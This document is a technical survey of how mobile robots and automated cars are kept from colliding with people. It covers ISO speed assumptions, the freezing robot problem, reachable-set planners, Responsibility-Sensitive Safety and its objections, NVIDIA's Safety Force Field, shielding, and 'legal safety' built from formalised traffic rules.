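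In ISO 13855, "full speed" means full walking speed. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by the equipment maker Pilz, gives the current values as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for arm and hand movement. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, uses the same walking speed for sensors that monitor a three-dimensional space. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), leaves out running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. It justifies its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", which is evidence about workplaces.

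These exclusions matter for the indoor robot, whose gap of 2.9 metres is enough for a walking adult but would have to be 4.7 metres for someone running at 3 m/s. The 2024 edition also adds a way to calculate the separation distance for mobile machines when nobody knows which direction a person will come from. The assumptions in ISO 13482 may change too. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics* listed the standard's second edition as a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition still applied.

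### The freezing robot problem

A robot that avoids every place a person could reach is likely to freeze in a crowd. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010. Their objection applies to any robot that first predicts where people will go and then looks for a gap, not only to robots that use worst-case methods.

If overly cautious predictions were the only cause of freezing, better ones would cure it. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, present an argument that better predictions aren't enough. Let $f^{(R)}$ be the robot's path, $J$ its cost, including the risk of collision, and $z_{1:T}$ everything the robot will observe up to time $T$. No planner can have an average cost lower than

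$$\mathbb{E}_{z_{1:T}}\Big[\min_{f^{(R)}} J\big(f^{(R)} \mid z_{1:T}\big)\Big]$$

which is the cost for a robot that knows the future before it chooses a path. In a dense crowd, even this cost can be prohibitive, because people walk too close together for a robot to fit between them. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. A robot that predicts everyone's path as if it were not there will never see the gap that would open when it approached.

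Assuming that everyone gives way would be just as wrong. A robot that planned this way would act as if it could control the crowd, and Trautman and Patel warn that it would be aggressive and potentially dangerous. They recommend treating the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicting how all of them will avoid each other.

The evidence comes from a robot driving through real crowds. With a planner that ignored cooperation, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, meaning the robot could not get through without a collision. With a cooperative planner, 19% of 108 runs were unsafe. All the planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre, and human operators steering the robot remotely did better than the planners at every density.

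These results are good evidence that cooperation matters, but they cover only unsafe runs, not runs in which the robot froze. The planners also used people's probable movements rather than reachable sets. A robot that plans for the worst case should freeze sooner, because its reachable sets include movements in which people make no room for it.

Liu and colleagues measured this more directly in simulation. Their robot had a top speed of 1.5 m/s and had to travel about 23 metres through 60 pedestrians. The table shows its average speed in metres per second under three safety rules.

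| Safety rule | Moving with the crowd | Crossing it | Moving against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People may move at full speed in any direction; the robot stops if they could reach it | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| The same assumption with fixed zones around the robot; it slows in the outer zone and stops in the inner one | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Reachable sets based on each person's current velocity | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

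No rule led to a collision while the robot was moving, but against the crowd, the strictest rule made the robot take almost nine minutes to travel 23 metres. Starting from each person's current velocity cut this to 2 minutes and 39 seconds. The simulated pedestrians were trying to avoid the robot, so a crowd that ignored it might have delayed it longer.

### Ways to keep the robot moving

The robot in the last row of the table did better partly because it took into account which way people were already walking, and partly because it looked ahead only as far as its own stopping time. Passive safety requires nothing more of a robot once it has stopped, so the reachable sets don't have to cover a longer period. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s can be 2.1 metres away after the indoor robot's stopping time of 1.3 seconds, but 16 metres away after ten seconds. A short horizon keeps the sets from growing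 until they cover everything. It doesn't help with people who are already within reach, which is why the robot still managed only 0.15 m/s against the crowd.

In *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Alkoby and Stone propose a planner that simulates possible sequences of moves by the robot and the people around it. The planner uses worst-case predictions of people's moves only at points that strongly affect the final outcome. Elsewhere it uses a model of how pedestrians usually behave.

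The planner had no collisions in simulations with several kinds of pedestrian, including some whose behaviour did not match its model. Lo and colleagues based these pedestrians on how people had reacted to a real robot, which is important because people react differently to robots than to each other. Their safety property is weaker than passive safety because it allows the robot to come very close to a person if it is moving slowly enough. The main risk is that the planner could misidentify which moments matter, and the simulations cannot rule that out for behaviour they did not include.

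*HumanHalo* relaxes a different part of the check. Liu and colleagues reject a command if the robot's space and a person's reachable set overlap at any moment. *HumanHalo* computes a reachable set for the drone as well, containing every position it could still get to after its next command. This set may overlap the person's, as long as the person's set does not contain all of it:

$$\mathcal{R}^R_k(u_0) \not\subseteq \mathcal{R}^H_k \quad \text{for every step } k$$

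Here $u_0$ is the drone's next command, and $R$ and $H$ stand for robot and human. If the drone's set were entirely inside the person's, the person could reach every position the drone could reach. Otherwise the drone can reach at least one position that the person cannot, and it can decide later whether to go there. The drone can also use learned forecasts of human movement to choose an efficient path, because the safety check does not depend on them.

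In simulated flights around recorded human movements, the drone kept at least half a metre from one or two people in every run, even when the forecasts were wrong. Around one person, with correct forecasts, it took 4.17 seconds on average to reach its goal, compared with 3.96 seconds with no safety constraint. In a corridor 2 metres wide, with a ceiling too low to fly over the person, the drone still never came too close, but it reached its goal in time in only 82% of runs. With the best earlier method, it reached its goal in time in 56% of runs and came too close to the person in 38%. A real drone also followed a walking person safely in all eight trials, each about a minute long.

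The proof behind these results shows only that the drone will be clear of the person at the next time step, 0.025 seconds later, if its sensors and its model of its own flight are exact. To extend this to the whole flight, *HumanHalo* assumes that whenever the drone has a safe command, it will have another at the next step. This held in all normal test runs, but *HumanHalo* does not prove it, because the method keeps no verified fallback like the stored braking manoeuvre of Liu and colleagues. Finding where such a fallback would always keep the drone safe would require solving the Hamilton-Jacobi game that the method was designed to avoid.

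The drone's policy set is also small, because it limits every part of the body to 1 m/s, well below the 1.6 m/s that ISO uses for walking. The resulting reachable sets contained every joint position in the recorded movements, but a brisk walk towards the drone would be outside Π. The limit can be raised, but flights would then be slower.

None of this helps the car much. Its horizon of 2.4 seconds is already as short as its brakes allow, and a person standing 2 metres from its path is the case where worst-case planning matters. Knowing that the person is standing still helps only if the designer also assumes a limit on how quickly they can start to run. To pass a busy pavement at 13 m/s, the car needs a smaller Π that excludes some movements people can physically make.

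## Assuming that other drivers behave reasonably

Human drivers pass busy pavements at normal speed because they assume that nobody will suddenly run into the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based a safety model for automated cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on assumptions like this one. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the *duty of care*, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, whereas RSS defines it in advance with numbers, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front.

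These numbers make Π much smaller. In the worst-case analysis, a car travelling at 13 m/s had to slow to 1.2 m/s for someone standing 2 metres from its path, because that person might run at 3 m/s. For a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest assuming that a standing pedestrian speeds up at no more than 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows down at the same rate. Such a person covers at most 0.5 metres, so the car doesn't have to slow down for them. On a road where cars have priority, the car may assume that people on the pavement stay there. It must still brake if a child runs out far enough ahead. But if the child is too close for the car to stop, under RSS the car is not responsible for hitting them.

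RSS, which originated at Mobileye, has five rules that the company presents as common sense. A car must keep a safe distance from the car in front, not cut in recklessly, give way even to drivers who wrongly take its right of way, take care where its view is blocked, and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

### The distance to the car in front

Suppose an automated car is following another car along a single lane. The worst case that RSS allows is that the front car brakes as hard as the assumptions permit, at a moment when the rear car is speeding up. The calculation uses these quantities:

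- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\max}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the least it will brake afterwards.
- $b_{\max}$ is the most the front car will brake.

During its response time the rear car travels at most $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of at most $v_r + \rho a_{\max}$. From that speed it needs $(v_r + \rho a_{\max})^2/2b_{\min}$ to stop. The front car travels at least $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$ before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room. The gap must cover the difference:

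$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\max})^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, RSS sets the distance to zero.

If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\rho$ = 0.5 s, $a_{\max}$ = 3, $b_{\min}$ = 4 and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s², the rear car travels 10.4 metres while it responds and 57.8 metres while it brakes. The front car travels 25 metres while braking, so the safe distance is about 43 metres. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

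| Change | Safe distance | What the guarantee then assumes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 m | The car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s² |
| $b_{\max}$ = 6 m/s² | 35 m | The car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s² |
| $b_{\max}$ infinite | 68 m | Nothing about braking; the car ahead may stop dead |
| $\rho$ = 1 s | 63 m | The automated car may take a full second to respond |
| $a_{\max}$ = 0 | 35 m | The automated car never speeds up while it responds |
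| $b_{\min}$ = 2 m/s² | 101 m | The automated car's brakes may work at only half strength |

Each parameter therefore helps determine which behaviour the guarantee covers. Lowering $b_{\max}$ from 8 to 6 shortens the required following distance by 8 metres because it excludes from Π every driver who brakes harder than 6 m/s². If the driver ahead nevertheless brakes at 8 m/s², the automated car can still need another 8 metres to stop when it reaches the stopped car, and hit it at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

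The claims about the automated car can leave a safety margin. A car that keeps a gap of 43 metres and then brakes at 8 m/s², twice the rate claimed for it, stops within 39 metres, so it would avoid hitting even a car that stopped instantly. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous situations for testing automated cars, describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. It replaces them with a version based on physical limits because it looks for situations that are hard but still possible to survive, and the ordinary RSS distances would rule out many of these as already unsafe.

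Designers can also work backwards from a distance that people already accept. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose a $b_{\min}$ of 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance would roughly match a German rule of thumb, under which the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. With the study's other values, the formula gives 48 metres at 100 km/h, close to the rule's 50. The match makes the distance familiar to drivers, but it does not show how hard the car ahead might brake.

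### A gap in the formula

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision that happens partway through braking, because it compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has much better brakes, its calculated stopping point could be behind the front car's even though the two would collide before stopping.

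Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the rear car gains 0.9 metres on the front car during its response time and another 1.5 metres before its speed falls to that of the front car, so it needs a gap of at least 2.4 metres. The original proof avoids this problem by taking $b_{\min}$ to be smaller than $b_{\max}$, but an engineer who copies only the formula can easily miss that condition. Koopman and colleagues add an equation for this case.

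### The proper response, and why it works

When the gap becomes too short, RSS requires a *proper response*. During its response time, the rear car may accelerate by no more than $a_{\max}$. It must then brake by at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it is stationary, it must not set off while the gap is too short.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which follows this rule never hits the car in front:

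1. The car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, since the gap would have to shrink to zero first.
3. If the gap becomes too short, it was still safe a moment before, so there is just enough room for the full response. The car responds and avoids a collision.
4. Either the gap becomes safe again, which returns the car to step 2, or the car stops and waits until it can return to step 1.

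The stored braking manoeuvre of Liu and colleagues relies on much the same argument. The main difference is in Π, which allows their pedestrian to do anything within physical limits but does not allow the front car in RSS to brake harder than $b_{\max}$ or drive backwards.

When there are many cars on the road, an RSS car works out its response to each of them separately and obeys the strictest limit. This is quick to compute, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that the responses never contradict each other. If they had required a car to speed up when another approached too fast from behind, it might have had to accelerate and brake at the same time. The drawback is that an RSS car depends on the driver behind it to keep a safe distance.

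For cars side by side, safety depends on the sideways gap. RSS assumes that during the response time each car may accelerate towards the other by at most $a_{\text{lat}}$, and that each then brings its sideways speed to zero at a rate of at least $b_{\text{lat}}$. If both start out driving straight, the safe sideways distance is

$$d_{\text{lat}} = \mu + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{lat}}\rho^2 + \frac{(a_{\text{lat}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

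where $\mu$ is a small allowance for the way all cars weave within their lanes. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and both rates at 1.5 m/s², this comes to 0.75 metres plus $\mu$.

Two cars are in danger only when both the sideways distance and the distance along the road are too short. The response depends on which distance became too short last. A car that was following another must brake, and a car that was alongside another must stop moving towards it. If a driver cutting in keeps moving over, the fifth rule requires the automated car to brake or swerve if that would avoid the crash without endangering anyone else. The automated car plans this manoeuvre assuming that the other driver will carry on as before, so the manoeuvre may fail if they do something different.

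At junctions, a car with priority may drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before entering its path. But a driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a car following all the rules never causes a collision, and that there would be no collisions if every road user followed them.

### Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a rival model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that replaces the list of rules with one principle. Every road user has a *safety procedure*, usually braking while keeping to the road. A road user's *claimed set* is all the places and times it could occupy during that procedure, from the gentlest braking the procedure allows to the hardest braking possible. The principle is that all road users must start their safety procedures,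 or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap.

The proof uses the fact that a claimed set does not grow while its owner carries out the safety procedure. If everyone starts the procedure in time, sets that were separate stay separate, and the cars do not collide. Like RSS, the proof covers drivers who brake when they should and no harder than the assumed maximum.

The two models differ most clearly in slow, dense traffic. A car that needs to merge into a full lane has to push in diagonally, and for a while it isn't clear of the car behind it either sideways or lengthwise. Nistér and colleagues argue that a model with separate sideways and lengthwise distances can't allow this manoeuvre. Safety Force Field treats both directions together and permits it.

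Safety Force Field also leaves right-of-way rules to a separate part of the software. An automated car must brake for a pedestrian who steps out against a red light, and Nistér and colleagues don't want collision avoidance to fail because the car misread a traffic sign.

The basic model also leaves out reaction time, so each manufacturer has to add its own margin for it. With constant braking at the rates used above, the claimed sets of two cars travelling at 20 m/s start to overlap at a gap of 25 metres. The RSS distance is 18 metres longer because it allows for half a second of response time, during which the rear car may be accelerating. Comparing the two models' distances therefore requires checking whether each includes this margin.

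Designers can give pedestrians a different safety procedure, such as "run in any direction you like as fast as you are able". The claimed set is then everywhere the person could run to, so the car again has to allow for the worst case described in the previous section.

### Assuming only that people try to avoid a crash

RSS describes how a reasonable driver behaves in each kind of situation. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues assume less about the driver. Their human driver may do anything until a crash can no longer be avoided with certainty. The driver then takes some action from a *backup set*, for example braking at any rate above a minimum while steering within 18 degrees of straight ahead. The driver also allows for the possibility that the robot will take its own backup action, which is to brake gradually.

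The robot can use any driving program, but a shield checks each action first. The shield computes every state that could follow if the robot took the action and then used its backup action while the human chose freely from the backup set. If none of these states is a collision and both vehicles always end at rest, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it takes its backup action. Inala and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe indefinitely with any human who meets the assumptions.

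They tested the shield on an aggressive driving program that ignored other people, in simulated merges, crossings and left turns. With the shield, the program had no unsafe runs with simulated humans and was only slightly slower than without it. An ordinary planner, which predicted that people would keep their current speed and direction, took much longer and still had some unsafe runs.

Inala and colleagues then had 18 people drive the other vehicle by keyboard, telling them to put safety first but try to beat the robot to their goal. The robot with the shield was again faster than the one with the ordinary planner, but this time somewhat less safe. Since the theorem rules out collisions with anyone in Π, some of these drivers must have behaved in ways Π doesn't include, if the program was correct. They may have braked too late or too gently. The researchers had set the shield as aggressively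 as they could without causing accidents with simulated humans, and they suggest using more cautious settings based on data from real drivers.

The method can also avoid the dangers of stopping, because the designer can choose another backup action. In one test the robot pulled over to the side of a highway. In another it drove clear of a junction before braking and never stopped inside it, though it took slightly longer to reach its goal.

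### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the numbers, because each number is an assumption that drivers, human or robotic, may make about others. The main international standard on the subject, IEEE 2846, comes from an engineering association, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It lists the assumptions a developer must consider in each of a set of driving situations. For a car following another, for example, the developer must assume a limit on how hard the car ahead may brake.

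The standard calls for assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) describes as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard gives the limits on this behaviour as symbols, and developers must find the values. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to choose and check them. A 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user, according to IEEE's list of standards. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

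Certad and colleagues tried to supply some of the missing values from almost three hours of drone video of a university campus in Aachen. They used the largest value they observed as the limit. Among 4,416 cases of a pedestrian beside a car, the highest sideways speed was 0.22 m/s. At that speed, a person would move only half a metre in the 2.4 seconds that a car at 13 m/s needs to stop.

But the 0.22 m/s comes from a situation defined as one in which the two paths never cross. People who step into the road fall under another situation, with its own limits. To rely on the lower figure, a car must already have determined that the person beside it isn't about to cross, which is what is in doubt. Some of the samples are also too small. The 73 cases with cyclists gave a maximum sideways speed of 0.0 m/s, a limit that real cyclists would soon exceed.

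*SafeCast* (2025), a method for forecasting traffic, estimates limits on road users' acceleration and braking from their own recorded movements. This suits forecasting and makes the forecasts less conservative in calm traffic. It would be a weak basis for a guarantee, because a driver who has driven gently for a minute has not shown how hard they can brake.

### Objections to RSS

Koopman and colleagues doubt that any fixed value of $b_{\max}$ is safe. They write that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², which is already more than the 8 m/s² in the example. Better tyres, upgraded brakes and even a stronger driver's leg can make a car brake harder. The automated car's own braking varies too, since brakes overheat and get wet, and a car on a tight bend has less grip left for braking.

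*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends RSS by arguing that a car which allowed for the strongest brakes in the world would have to follow every car as if it were a race car. That would be safe but not useful, and it would slow traffic. This explains why there has to be a limit on the braking a car allows for, but not where the limit should be. Koopman and colleagues (one of whom worked at Intel, whose test fleet with Mobileye used RSS) propose dividing the operating domain into small parts, such as dry flat roads and icy hills, each with its own strict limits and its own proof. It remains uncertain whether the car can tell which part it is in, and a car that mistakes ice for wet asphalt will apply the wrong proof.

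Even moderate limits affect traffic. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found that human drivers on highways stay an average of 1.42 seconds behind the car in front. At 20 m/s that is 28 metres, compared with 43 under RSS. If each car is 5 metres long, a lane carries about 2,150 cars an hour at the human distance and 1,500 at the RSS distance. *Vision Zero* (2019) addresses the concern about traffic flow with a more general definition, which doesn't require braking to be at a constant rate. Under this definition, a car that can stop sooner may follow more closely.

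The 28-metre figure is also relevant to the objection that behaviour outside the limits is common. Under RSS, the driver behind an automated car must also keep a safe distance. With the values above, an average driver falls 15 metres short, and allowing for slower human reactions would increase the required distance. The proof that nobody crashes if everyone complies therefore assumes a following distance that the average driver doesn't keep. The proof that the automated car won't hit the car in front still holds, because it doesn't depend on the driver behind.

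People injured in a crash have little reason to care whether the automated car followed its rules. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) searched for failures in simulation and found a run that ended in a collision even though RSS classified the car's behaviour as proper at every step. Defenders of these models accept that such crashes will happen. Nistér and colleagues consider it reasonable to ask a car to do more than its share to make up for irresponsible drivers, but not to require less than its share. The fifth rule of RSS is meant to make up for such drivers, but it does not guarantee that the car will avoid a crash.

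How often following RSS would help depends on which crashes are considered. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generated collisions from recorded traffic and compared the cars' driving with three models of a competent driver. In the main test, 97.1% of the collisions were preventable under RSS, more than under either of the other models. But in some cases a car following RSS would still have crashed where one following the other models would have recovered. The method is designed to find collisions that the tested car could have prevented, so the 97.1% is not an estimate for real roads.

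### Rules as a guard on learned drivers

RSS doesn't depend on how a car makes its decisions, so engineers can combine it with driving systems that nobody knows how to verify. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which any driving system may control the car while the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a simple backup controller takes over, carries out the proper response, and returns control once the car is clearly safe again.

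*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on an end-to-end system, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Its guard turns five rules into limits on throttle, brakes and steering. One rule uses an RSS-style stopping distance for obstacles on the planned path, and the others cover speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. If a command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command within the limits.

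The researchers ran the same network with and without the guard on 100 simulated routes with unfamiliar hazards. The guard raised the share of routes completed cleanly from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. Collisions with other vehicles, which RSS mainly addresses, fell only from 4.7% to 3.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The car also drove too slowly on 92.0% of routes, up from 72.3%, and ran out of time more often. On familiar routes, the guard slightly lowered the share completed cleanly.

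The guard needs no retraining, but it acts only on obstacles that the sensors and the network detect. Its distance formula also leaves out the term for acceleration during the response time, so the guard would need a separate proof even with perfect sensors.

*CoSafe* (2026) describes another safety layer, which monitors driving systems as they run in mixed traffic. In simulation, it reduced safety violations by 87.8% overall but did not eliminate them. It also improved the driving scores of two systems that already used messages from other vehicles to learn about hazards out of sight.

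A guard that can only veto commands depends on the planner to produce a safer one. In one of the tests by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the network steered into the oncoming lane, the guard found no acceptable way forward, and the car stopped there until the test timed out. The benchmark recorded no collision, but on a real road the car would have been in the path of oncoming traffic.

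## Removing movements that traffic law forbids

The limits in RSS are engineers' estimates of what reasonable drivers do, but written traffic law already sets limits for everyone on the road. For example, pedestrians without priority must stay off the roadway, and drivers must not cut in too close in front of another car. Matthias Althoff's research group at the Technical University of Munich uses such rules to shrink Π. Its software computes where each road user could physically go, removes the places the law forbids them to be, and checks the car's plan against what remains.

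Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, call the resulting guarantee *legal safety*. It means the car never causes an accident as long as other people follow the rules the software assumes. Another driver can still hit it from behind. Koschi and Althoff expect the objection that nobody can restrict what other people do, and reply that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than no guarantee.

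### From a statute to a formula

Traffic laws are in ordinary language, and their exceptions are often in a different paragraph from the rule. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, worked through the German rules for dual carriageways in three steps:

1. They split each rule into a premise, which states when it applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must then do.
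2. They looked for exceptions and built them into the premise.
3. They broke both parts down into statements that a computer can check, such as "car A is behind car B".

The ban on overtaking on the right, for instance, does not apply in acceleration lanes, in lanes that leave the main carriageway or in dense traffic, so the premise excludes these cases.

The result is a formula in *temporal logic*, which adds words for time, such as "always" and "until", to ordinary logic. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, give this example:

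$$\mathbf{G}\big(\textit{por} \rightarrow (\textit{sd}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{pos})\big)$$

The three statements are "pedestrian on the road" (*por*), "the car slows down" (*sd*) and "pedestrian on the sidewalk" (*pos*). **G** means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and **U** means "until". The formula means that, at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the sidewalk.

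A formula can be stricter than the sentence it came from. For example, "until" in standard temporal logic also requires the second event to happen eventually. If the pedestrian never leaves the road, the formula is false no matter how carefully the car drives.

### Cutting down the reachable set

Koschi and Althoff run several simple models of each road user side by side. One limits acceleration, another limits speed, and others keep vehicles in the lanes they may use. Each model $i$ produces a reachable set $\mathcal{R}_i$ that contains every lawful movement along with some unlawful ones. The prediction is the overlap of all the sets:

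$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pred}}(t) = \bigcap_i \mathcal{R}_i(t)$$

Every lawful movement is in each set, so it is also in their overlap. If the software lacks some traffic rule, the overlap is larger than necessary, which makes the car drive more slowly but no less safely. This is useful because few researchers have formalised a whole traffic code. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes the task as arduous and notes that researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for motorways.

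Most of the legal limits come from articles of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which Germany's traffic code builds. Under these limits, vehicles do not reverse, take someone else's priority or merge too close in front of the automated car. Designers can loosen a limit or switch it off. For example, multiplying the speed limit by 1.2 on a 50 km/h road covers drivers who go up to 60 km/h.

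The car checks its plan against these predicted sets the same way Liu and colleagues' robot does. For a guarantee without a time limit, the plan must also end in a state that stays safe forever. Koschi and Althoff tested the prediction on a BMW 7 Series in real traffic, and it runs fast enough for the car to replan 50 times a second. They report that earlier work had shown that the method does not make the car overly cautious in left turns across oncoming traffic. Mehdipour and colleagues also mention a study that applied legal safety to critical urban situations recorded in real traffic.

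Koschi, Pek and colleagues extended the method to pedestrians in 2018, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*. They start from the same two discs as Liu and colleagues, with the same limits on speed and acceleration, and keep only the parts of the set that four traffic rules allow. The pavement is always allowed. The table shows what other areas the software permits while each rule holds, and after the pedestrian has broken it or can no longer keep it.

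| Rule | While it holds | Once it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at a crossing only with priority | Crossings where the pedestrian has priority | All crossings |
| Stay off the road outside crossings | Nothing | A disc large enough to stop in when slowing at 0.6 m/s² |
| Do not cross the road outside crossings | Nothing | A corridor 2 metres wide, straight across |
| Do not walk along the road | Nothing | A strip 1 metre wide along the edge |

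The evidence for the physical part of this model is strong. Koschi and colleagues predicted the movements of 11 pedestrians for a total of 7,008 seconds, and the pedestrians never left their physical reachable sets. None of 389 pedestrians left theirs on the Zurich street that Liu and colleagues had used, where some people had exceeded the limits. One likely reason is that the newer software raises the limits for anyone it sees moving faster. But the first test covered only people who were walking, and Koschi and colleagues did not measure how often people leave the smaller sets that remain after the rules are applied. Legal safety depends on how often that happens.

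Rules about sequences of events are harder to apply to a set than rules about places. Suppose a driver must either clear a junction before the light changes or be waiting behind the line afterwards. Every possible path may satisfy one of the two conditions while the reachable set as a whole satisfies neither, so a program that tests the whole set wrongly reports a violation. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid this by tracking which starting states and actions lead to which part of the set. Their program can then remove only the movements that break the rule. It handles only linear models of motion, which include the simple pedestrian model above.

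### What the rules do for the car in town

In the worst-case example, a car travelling at 13 m/s had to slow to 1.2 m/s in case a person standing 2 metres from its path ran into the road. If the person has no priority there, the rules exclude this movement, so the person's legal set ends at the kerb and the car can pass at 13 m/s. On a 200-metre street lined with such people, the drive takes 15 seconds instead of nearly three minutes.

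A pedestrian waiting at a zebra crossing may step out at any moment, so that movement stays in the set the car must allow for. The car must be able to stop before the crossing, which limits its speed to 8.8 m/s when it is 10 metres away and 5.6 m/s when it is 5 metres away. It therefore gives way, as a human driver should. Here the traffic rules exclude only people running along the road towards the car.

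Reachable sets can be too large at crossings even when everyone obeys the law. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes one pedestrian on a zebra crossing with two automated vehicles approaching. Conventional methods overestimate the area the pedestrian could reach so much that neither vehicle can proceed.

People moving towards the kerb fall between these cases. The model assumes that pedestrians slow down at no more than 0.6 m/s², so someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs about 1.6 metres to stop. If they are closer than that and walking straight towards the road, they count as unable to stay off it, although most people can stop within a step or two. The car will therefore slow down for many pedestrians who would have stopped anyway.

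A person with one foot on the road has a similar effect, because the software then adds the 1-metre-wide strip. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.25-metre lane has about 0.7 metres of free lane on each side, so the strip reaches into its path.

On a street with a clear kerb, the rules therefore let the vehicle drive at normal speed past people who are standing still or walking along the pavement. They help less where people often turn towards the road, and hardly at all where pedestrians have priority.

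### When someone breaks a rule

The same acceleration limit errs in the other direction when a standing person suddenly runs. The software keeps predicting that they will stay on the pavement until it detects them doing something else.

CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the group's open-source prediction tool, stops applying an assumption to a road user as soon as it detects that they have violated it. The set of positions it predicts for that road user then grows, leaving less space for the car. Koschi and colleagues show this with a recorded pedestrian who stepped onto the road at 1.40 m/s. The software first predicted that the pedestrian would stop before reaching the other side. Half a second later, the pedestrian had taken another step and sped up to 1.58 m/s, so the software predicted a full crossing instead.

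By then, the guarantee may no longer hold, because the car checked its current plan and its fallback manoeuvre only against the smaller set, and neither has to be safe against the larger one. Koschi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated pedestrian who walks onto a crossing against a red light while a car approaches at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h). Once the pedestrian is on the crossing, the car can avoid a collision only by swerving into the lane to its left. If another vehicle is in that lane, the car has no safe option. At 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), it could also have braked in time, but legal safety does not require the car to slow down for someone who still appears to be obeying the rules.

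Suppose the car is travelling at 13 m/s when a child runs off the pavement into its path 12 metres ahead. Even if the car brakes fully, it hits the child at about 9.6 m/s (35 km/h). As in RSS, such a collision does not break the guarantee.

It is less clear whether the car acted lawfully. Koschi and colleagues cite an article of the Vienna Convention that requires drivers to take precautions to avoid endangering pedestrians, and they take it to cover pedestrians who break the rules. A car that drives at full speed past a child playing by the road may satisfy every formalised rule and still violate this duty. They suggest that a separate program could recognise such a child and drop the assumptions in advance. The car would then slow down in time, but there is no proof that the program will always recognise the danger.

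### How often people break the rules

The practical value of a proof of legal safety depends on how often people break the rules, although the proof itself does not. Esterle and colleagues measured how often drivers break them by checking their formulas against recorded traffic at two merging sites, one in Germany and one in China. Drivers were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. At both sites, roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind. About 1% of vehicles in Germany and more than 2% in China broke the rule that cars should take turns where two lanes merge.

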